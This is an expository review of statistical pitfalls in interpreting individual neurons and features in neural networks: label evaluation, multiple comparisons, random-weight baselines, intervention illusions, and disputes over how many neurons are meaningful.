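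How bad the label is depends on how much weak firings count. If the 200 inputs with the concept activate the unit at 10 and the other 800 activate it at 1, the correlation over all 100,000 inputs is 0.88. If every firing has the same strength, the correlation is 0.40. The F1 score is 0.32 in both cases if any activation above zero counts as firing. With a threshold of 5, it rises to 0.89 in the first case. Correlation and the F1 score both pass the sanity checks, so those checks can't settle the disagreement over weak firings between the curve-detector team and Huang and colleagues. Reporting results at several thresholds at least lets readers see which case applies.

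Covering the whole range is expensive if people label the inputs. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also titled *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that testing one label for one unit costs about $600 with three raters per picture. Labelling a random sample is cheaper but finds too few examples of the concept. In the example above, 100 random inputs would contain 0.25 examples on average.

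Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling. A model that matches pictures to text estimates which inputs contain the concept, and inputs that both activate the unit strongly and probably contain the concept are more likely to be selected. To remove the resulting bias, an input that is 20 times as likely to be selected as under random sampling counts one twentieth as much. A test on top and random inputs also favours strong activations, but without this correction. For the same precision, importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling. It probably works less well when the helper model is bad at recognising the concept, because an example the model misses is unlikely to be selected and has a very large weight if it is.

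Raters also make mistakes. In a small trial, online workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. With one rater per input, about 13,000 false sightings would far outnumber the 250 real examples. The team therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. If a picture has a 1% chance of containing the concept before anyone rates it, one "yes" raises this to only about 6%, while a "yes" from all three of three raters raises it to 75%.

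### Searching among millions of pairs

A larger dataset won't help if the search itself produces the match. Consider a layer of 4,096 units and a list of 1,000 concepts. A researcher tests every pair and accepts those that chance would produce less than one time in 1,000. If no unit tracks anything, the expected number of matches is still

$$4{,}096\times 1{,}000\times 0.001=4{,}096$$

or one for every unit in the layer. A paper could present the best 20 of these as discoveries, and each would look highly significant on its own.

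The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match below 5% here, each pair needs a p-value below about 0.000000012. This is stricter than necessary when concepts overlap, as "dog" and "animal" do.

Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) applied such a correction to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency patients and searched for neurons associated with particular diagnoses. For each of four prediction tasks, they tested the pair of neuron and diagnosis that stood out most. Only two of the four were significant. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, one neuron looked promising because, by their measure, 53% of its association with all the diagnoses was with transport accidents. After the correction, the p-value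 was 0.89, so a search of this size would often by chance find a pair that stood out as much.

Their calculation assumed that neurons and diagnoses were independent, which they acknowledged was not realistic. Their follow-up paper, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), used a permutation test instead. This test repeatedly shuffles the diagnoses among patients, keeping each patient's set of diagnoses together, and reruns the whole search after each shuffle. The best score from each rerun shows how good a match can get by luck alone, and a real pair counts only if it beats nearly all of these scores. Congenital malformations and transport accidents, the diagnoses in the two earlier significant pairs, were not among the leading diagnoses this time. But *ConceptTracer* also used a newer version of TabPFN and left out rare diagnoses, so it isn't clear how much of the change was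 due to the better test.

The size of the search affects the margin of error as well. Yan and colleagues prove a bound for the case where someone searches a set $C$ of concepts for the one that best fits a unit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score of every concept in the set is within this distance of its true score:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For accuracy, $m$ is the number of inputs. For precision, it is only the number that make the unit fire, and for recall, only the number that contain the concept. For the unit in the F1 example, with $|C|=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, accuracy is reliable to within 0.7 percentage points, precision to within 7 and recall to within 15. Testing only one concept would have narrowed the margin for recall to 9 points, which is a practical reason to state the concept in advance.

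Their method also addresses stability by resampling the dataset many times and repeating the search on each sample. It then reports a set of candidate concepts instead of just one, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right concept. But resampling can't replace a second dataset. For example, resampling Quora questions many times would not have exposed the illusion in BERT.

### The dead salmon

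In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in a standard way. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a worse form, because correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases. An association can be far too strong to be luck and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. If $B$ such copies give scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the real network gives $T$, the p-value is

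$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies with }T_b\ge T}{B+1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The test works with any score, including the best F1 score from a search over all units and concepts. In that case every random copy gets the same search, so the comparison also corrects for the size of the search. Le and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2011, when they searched one untrained network for its best face unit.

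The paper tried the test on classifiers that read a property from a whole layer of BERT. At telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the classifiers for every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 copies with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, as the autoencoder results on untrained transformers also suggest. Comparing with random copies separates what the network learned from what was already in the input, which comparing with guessing doesn't do.

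A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, so the experiment tested what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the last layers their advantage over the random copies was clearly significant.

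Three controls test different parts of a claim about a unit. Shuffling the labels shows whether the unit has any association with a concept, but a unit that follows hospital markings would easily pass this test for opacity. Comparing the network with one that has random weights shows whether training produced the association. Randomly rotating a layer's activations shows whether the neurons' own directions matter. A claim that a trained network has a special face neuron needs all three controls, but a claim that some direction in the layer carries information about faces doesn't need the rotation.

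*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, including random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the possible objection that better methods would solve these problems without so much statistics. It exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. That seems sensible, since research on curve detectors began with people looking at pictures.

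### How interventions can mislead

Intervening on a unit is the only way to show that the network uses it, but the result can be a false positive or a false negative. The same paper gives a minimal example in which a real effect stays hidden. A network receives an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Intervention | Output when $X=1$ | Output when $X=0$ |
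|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing only $A$ or only $B$ changes nothing, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that the network uses neither. A researcher who looks for the smallest set of units that keeps the network working will find either $A$ or $B$, depending on where they start, and may wrongly report that the other plays no part. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 shows that $A$ affects the output.

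Something similar happens in language models. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed a component that had seemed important and found that the model's behaviour hardly changed, because other components compensated. They called this the hydra effect. Removing units in groups helps, as it did with the ski resorts, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which units can replace each other, and this may vary from one input to the next.

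The opposite mistake is to create an effect that the unit never has in normal use. Suppose a unit's activation never exceeds 5 on real inputs, and a later unit computes $\max(0,\;0.5a-5)$ from it. The later unit is then zero on all real inputs. If someone sets the first unit to 50, the later unit jumps to 20 and may change the output dramatically. The experiment has found a real connection, but that connection has no effect on the network's ordinary behaviour.

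Keeping to realistic values doesn't fully solve this for directions that combine several neurons. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron 2 can affect the output but is 0 on all real inputs. A researcher tests the direction that weights both equally by copying its value from an input with the concept to one without. This changes the two neurons from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because neuron 2 has moved. The direction appears to carry the concept and control the output, but neither neuron does both. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of illusion in 2023, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the failures of causal methods.

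Researchers can reduce these risks by using values recorded on real inputs, as Huang and colleagues did in their experiment with years. They can also check whether changing other, equally active units by the same amount has the same effect. And they can repeat the intervention in a network with random weights, because some methods for matching a network's parts to the steps of an algorithm can find a match even in a random network.

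Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a label can describe the inputs that make a unit fire or the unit's effect on the output, and that the two may need different labels. For example, if raising the activation of a full-stop neuron produces capital letters but no extra full stops, the label "full stops" is still right about when the neuron fires. Their framework covers only labels for the inputs.

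## Why estimates of how common meaningful units are differ

Raters counted 141 of the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet as object detectors, while GPT-4 wrote highly rated explanations for well under 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Later estimates differ just as much, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

Olah and colleagues gave an overall judgement about InceptionV1 but no figure. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, rated 660 randomly chosen neurons from language models, some of which had a new activation function. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started with a list of over 100 features, such as "is French", and searched for the neurons that best predicted each one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in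 separately trained copies of a model, because they thought such neurons were more likely to have a single meaning. Knauer and Rodner compared the units of TabPFN, the network for tables of data, with a list of medical diagnoses.

| Source | Model | Layers | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | InceptionV1 | various | a person can understand the neuron, or another direction, after long study | "the typical case" |
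| *Softmax Linear Units* | language models with 1 to 40 layers | feed-forward | one rule covers 80% of the strongest firings | about 35%, or 60% with the new function |
| *Softmax Linear Units* | language model with 64 layers | feed-forward | the same | 33%, or 42% with the new function |
| Gurnee and colleagues (2023) | seven Pythia models | feed-forward | the neuron predicts a feature on the list | no overall share |
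| Gurnee and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M | feed-forward | a close match in each of several copies | 1.2% to 1.3% |
| Gurnee and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 small | feed-forward | the same | 4.2% |
| Knauer and Rodner | TabPFN | all 12 | the unit stands out for one diagnosis | a minority, no figure |

### Where to put the cut-off

The 1.3% for GPT-2 medium is 1,253 of 98,304 neurons. For each neuron $i$, Gurnee and colleagues found the most similar neuron in each of four other copies and subtracted the best match they could get from random combinations of neurons:

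$$\text{excess}_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\max_j \rho^{\,m}_{ij}-\max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$ over 100 million tokens, and $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the same for a random combination. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say there is "no principled threshold". If random combinations reach 0.25, a neuron whose best matches average 0.80 passes and one whose best matches average 0.70 fails.

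The criterion also measures meaning only indirectly. A neuron could follow a nameable property perfectly and still fail to meet it because the other copies spread that property over several neurons. A neuron could also meet it without having a clear interpretation, although the universal neurons that the team inspected usually had one.

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons, which would explain the higher figure for GPT-2 small. But Pythia-160M is about as small as GPT-2 small and has the same low share as GPT-2 medium, so size can't be the whole explanation.

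### Strong firings, or all of them

For each neuron in *Softmax Linear Units*, a rater spent a minute or two looking at about 20 passages that made it fire strongly, then decided whether one rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. The raters did not know which model a neuron came from. With 60 neurons per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points. The difference between 33% and 42% in the largest model could therefore easily be chance, but the rise from 35% to 60% across four smaller models is too large to be chance.

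One of the three raters accepted only about 20% of the neurons in ordinary models as meaningful, while the other two accepted about 40%. When the team later discussed the difference, this rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations. Counting weak activations against a neuron can therefore halve the share judged meaningful.

The new activation function makes this choice more important. It multiplies each neuron's sum $x_i$ by a fraction that depends on all the other sums in the layer:

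$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If one neuron has a sum of 4 and three others have 0, the first keeps about 3.8. If all four have a sum of 1, each keeps only 0.25. The function mostly preserves a feature that sits on one neuron and greatly weakens one spread over many.

On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the loss by adding a step that rescales the layer's output, but came to suspect that this step lets the network keep overlapping features in faint activations and amplify them afterwards. The raters saw the activations before the rescaling, so part of the apparent improvement may come from features moving into faint activations that the raters did not examine. In a note added later, the team said it had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by the examples that activate them most strongly.

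A neuron's top examples can mislead a rater. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model fires at the end of "prime factors" and of many unrelated phrases. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for its top 20 examples, 16 were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A rater who saw only those 20 would probably have called it a neuron for a German word fragment, and it would have met the 80% standard exactly.

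### Which network, and which layer

Polysemantic neurons seem especially common in language models, according to *Softmax Linear Units*, so an estimate from InceptionV1 may not apply to them. The share of polysemantic neurons probably also varies between the layers of a single model.

The early layers of a language model recognise phrases, among other things. The model receives "social security" as two tokens, for example, but the pair means something quite different from its parts. There are far more such phrases than neurons, but only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so features for different phrases never occur together and can share neurons with little confusion. A feature for French text, however, applies to every word of a passage and coincides with many other kinds of features, so sharing a neuron with them would cause constant interference.

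In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seemed to be devoted to French, to code in the programming language Go and to patent documents. The neurons that responded to 21 two-word phrases also fired for many unrelated phrases. Statistics of the weights suggested that the first quarter of the layers relies much more on superposition than the rest. Even so, the most common universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to one particular word or part of a word, and most of these are in the first two layers. A survey of early layers can therefore find many neurons that respond to one thing, many that respond to unrelated things, or both, depending on which concepts it tests.

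### Fixed lists and chosen examples

Some low estimates may partly reflect the list of concepts. For TabPFN, Knauer and Rodner first calculated how unusual a unit's association with each diagnosis was compared with that of other units. Selectivity is the share of the unit's total that belongs to one diagnosis:

$$\text{selectivity}_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_{ic}},\qquad s_{ij}=-\log p_{ij}$$

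where $p_{ij}$ is the fraction of units associated with diagnosis $j$ at least as strongly as unit $i$ is. The highest value was 0.73, which they considered moderate and too low for a grandmother cell. The score depends on how long the list is. A unit without any preference averages 0.20 on a list of five diagnoses and 0.05 on a list of twenty.

The estimate also depends on which concepts the list leaves out. In one task, the unit that stood out for transport accidents was most closely related to recent hospital stays, oxygen levels and the urgency score given on arrival. Knauer and Rodner thought it might combine signs of a chest injury. It could just as well track how ill the patient is, an ordinary concept that a list of diagnoses would leave out.

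A label chosen in advance can also be slightly too narrow. One Pythia neuron detected scientific paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95 in a test that compared titles with random other text. In a larger body of text, titles accounted for less than half of its firings, and the rest were section headings. The neuron has low precision if the label is "paper title" but looks excellent if the label is "title or heading". Researchers who can adjust labels after seeing the data will nearly always count more meaningful units than those who can't, but only labels chosen beforehand test a prediction.

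Searching for neurons that match a list of concepts can't establish the overall share of neurons that are meaningful, because it leaves the other neurons unexamined. If each of 100 searches found one perfect neuron, those neurons would make up 0.8% of the roughly 12,000 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.02% of the 524,000 in the largest.

Published examples are even less representative. Besides its random sample, *Softmax Linear Units* presents neurons that the team selected while exploring, such as one that fires on numbers only when they count people. Almost all of the selected neurons have a clear meaning, but a rater could find no meaning in about 40% of the randomly chosen ones, even with the new activation function.

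### Does the network have to use the unit?

When Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron in the smallest Pythia model to zero, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8%. Removing a French neuron from the largest model raised the error by only 0.2%, perhaps because that model has over 40 times as many neurons, including others with the same function. Both neurons count as meaningful if a unit only has to respond to a concept. If "meaningful" also requires that the network depend on the unit, the second is a doubtful case.

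*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly worsens a model's predictions, and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages of training. These results are evidence that the neurons are important to how the models work, but not that their labels are right.

Requiring an effect can also add units to the count. In its last layer GPT-2 medium has a neuron with unusually large weights that hardly favours any word over another. What it does is increase the overall size of the model's running total just before a step that divides by that size, so the scores of all the words shrink together. If two words have scores of 4 and 2, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. If the scores shrink to 2 and 1, the probability falls to 73%. The neuron makes the model less certain, which is easy to say in words, but someone who only read the texts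 that activate it might never find out. (Its effect was not the same everywhere, and Gurnee and colleagues thought the full mechanism might be more complicated.)

Other neurons fire when a year is likely to come next and make years less probable. "Year" describes their input fairly well but is backwards as a description of their effect.

### Circuits in ordinary neurons

Low estimates had encouraged many researchers to give up on neurons and work with SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this was premature. They looked for circuits (sets of connected units that together produce one behaviour) in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

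One behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The team used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the choice. They then let only the top neurons work normally on 40 new pairs, fixed all the others at their average activations, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

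where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the preference is 6 in the whole model, 0 with nothing and 5.4 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Fixing those 200 instead of the others removed almost all of the preference. The model has 458,752 such neurons. (The study counts a neuron twice if it matters at two different words, so the number of separate neurons may be lower still.)

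Circuits built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than circuits of the same size built from neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features partly because they used the output of a feed-forward layer, which has no privileged basis, instead of the layer's neurons. Circuits built from the entries of that output needed about 100 times as many units.

This result shows that neurons are more useful than commonly thought, but not that each of the 100 has only one meaning. The test sentences followed four simple templates and contained no web addresses or Korean text, so a neuron that fires for plural subjects, web addresses and Korean text would appear to fire only for plural subjects.

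A set of neurons can identify a concept well because its members differ in what else they respond to. In another Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that fire for "social security". Each also fires for many other phrases, some of them more strongly, so "social security neuron" would be a poor name for any of the three. Because the other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, adding up the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

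Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They hand-picked 23 of the 257 neurons in the circuit for their particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups with names such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Both can help the model reach "Austin" without representing the concept their group is named after.

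Changing the activations of a group usually had the effect you would expect from its name. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Only the "state" group failed to change the top answer. The team chose the strength of each change for this one question, so the test was fairly easy to pass. A single "say a capital" neuron gave stronger evidence. Changing its activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. In GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues had found no task in which one neuron was enough to do that.

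### What each side counts as evidence

Olah and colleagues expect most neurons, or else other directions, to make sense after enough study. Their evidence includes neurons that baffled them at first and later turned out to do something simple, such as the high-low frequency detectors. Their discovery of curve detectors in several networks also supports this view. They admit that polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

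Polysemantic neurons don't refute this position, because it allows for other directions. That also makes it hard to test, since a layer has infinitely many directions and a defender can always say that nobody has studied the hard-to-interpret ones for long enough. A fairer test would draw neurons or SAE features at random, study each for a fixed amount of time, and check the resulting labels on new data. If most labels failed, defenders would need a better explanation than lack of time.

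Others accept that meaningful neurons exist but consider them a minority. Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons in GPT-2 as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. Freiesleben reaches a similar conclusion by separating three assumptions. He finds strong evidence that networks perform well, mixed evidence that they learn human concepts, and very weak evidence that they store those concepts in single units, because the units often respond only weakly to their supposed concepts and don't play the same role in the network's predictions.

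He names Olah's group as perhaps the strongest proponents of that last assumption. This is slightly unfair, since they wrote about directions and described polysemantic neurons themselves. His argument is compatible with a network storing human concepts across whole layers. By his own two conditions, he should change his mind about single units if randomly chosen ones had high hit rates and precision, and if removing them specifically impaired the network's handling of the matching concept. The "say a capital" neuron meets part of this standard, but the team selected it for its large effect, not at random.

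More radically, human concepts may not be the right vocabulary at all. One Pythia neuron fires on most verbs but not on passive verbs or certain participles. Gurnee and colleagues took such cases as a warning not to expect a model to divide up language as people do. *Softmax Linear Units* raises the possibility of "alien features", which would be real but hard for people to understand.

The scope of this doubt depends on what counts as a human concept. Freiesleben sets a generous standard, under which at least one person has to use the concept and be able to communicate about it. By that standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and a boundary between fine detail and a smooth pattern became one no later than when researchers described the neurons that detect it. Some alien features may therefore lack only a name, and the radical doubt and Olah's optimism largely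 agree about those. They disagree about features that no description of manageable length would fit.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind but was giving his own views, questioned whether features are the right starting point for interpreting networks. The weak form of the hypothesis is that networks represent many things as directions, and the strong form is that they represent essentially everything this way. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, because finding many such directions reveals little about what else the network contains. Some of a network's abilities may not involve a representation at all. For example, a pocket calculator gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but no part of it represents the rule that order doesn't matter.

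Smith said that a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of directions with specific functions would count against the strong form of the hypothesis. The loop of activations for the days of the week is a possible example. He added that people could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which he called a common move. He later thought he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title.

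A language model still predicts text fairly well when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations, which defenders of the strong form could cite as evidence. Bushnaq warns in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this result is easy to overrate. Prediction error gets harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might still raise the error by only a fraction of a unit. A set of directions that preserved nearly all of a large model's ability would be better evidence for the strong form. To answer the doubt about human concepts as well, those directions would need labels that stayed accurate on new text.
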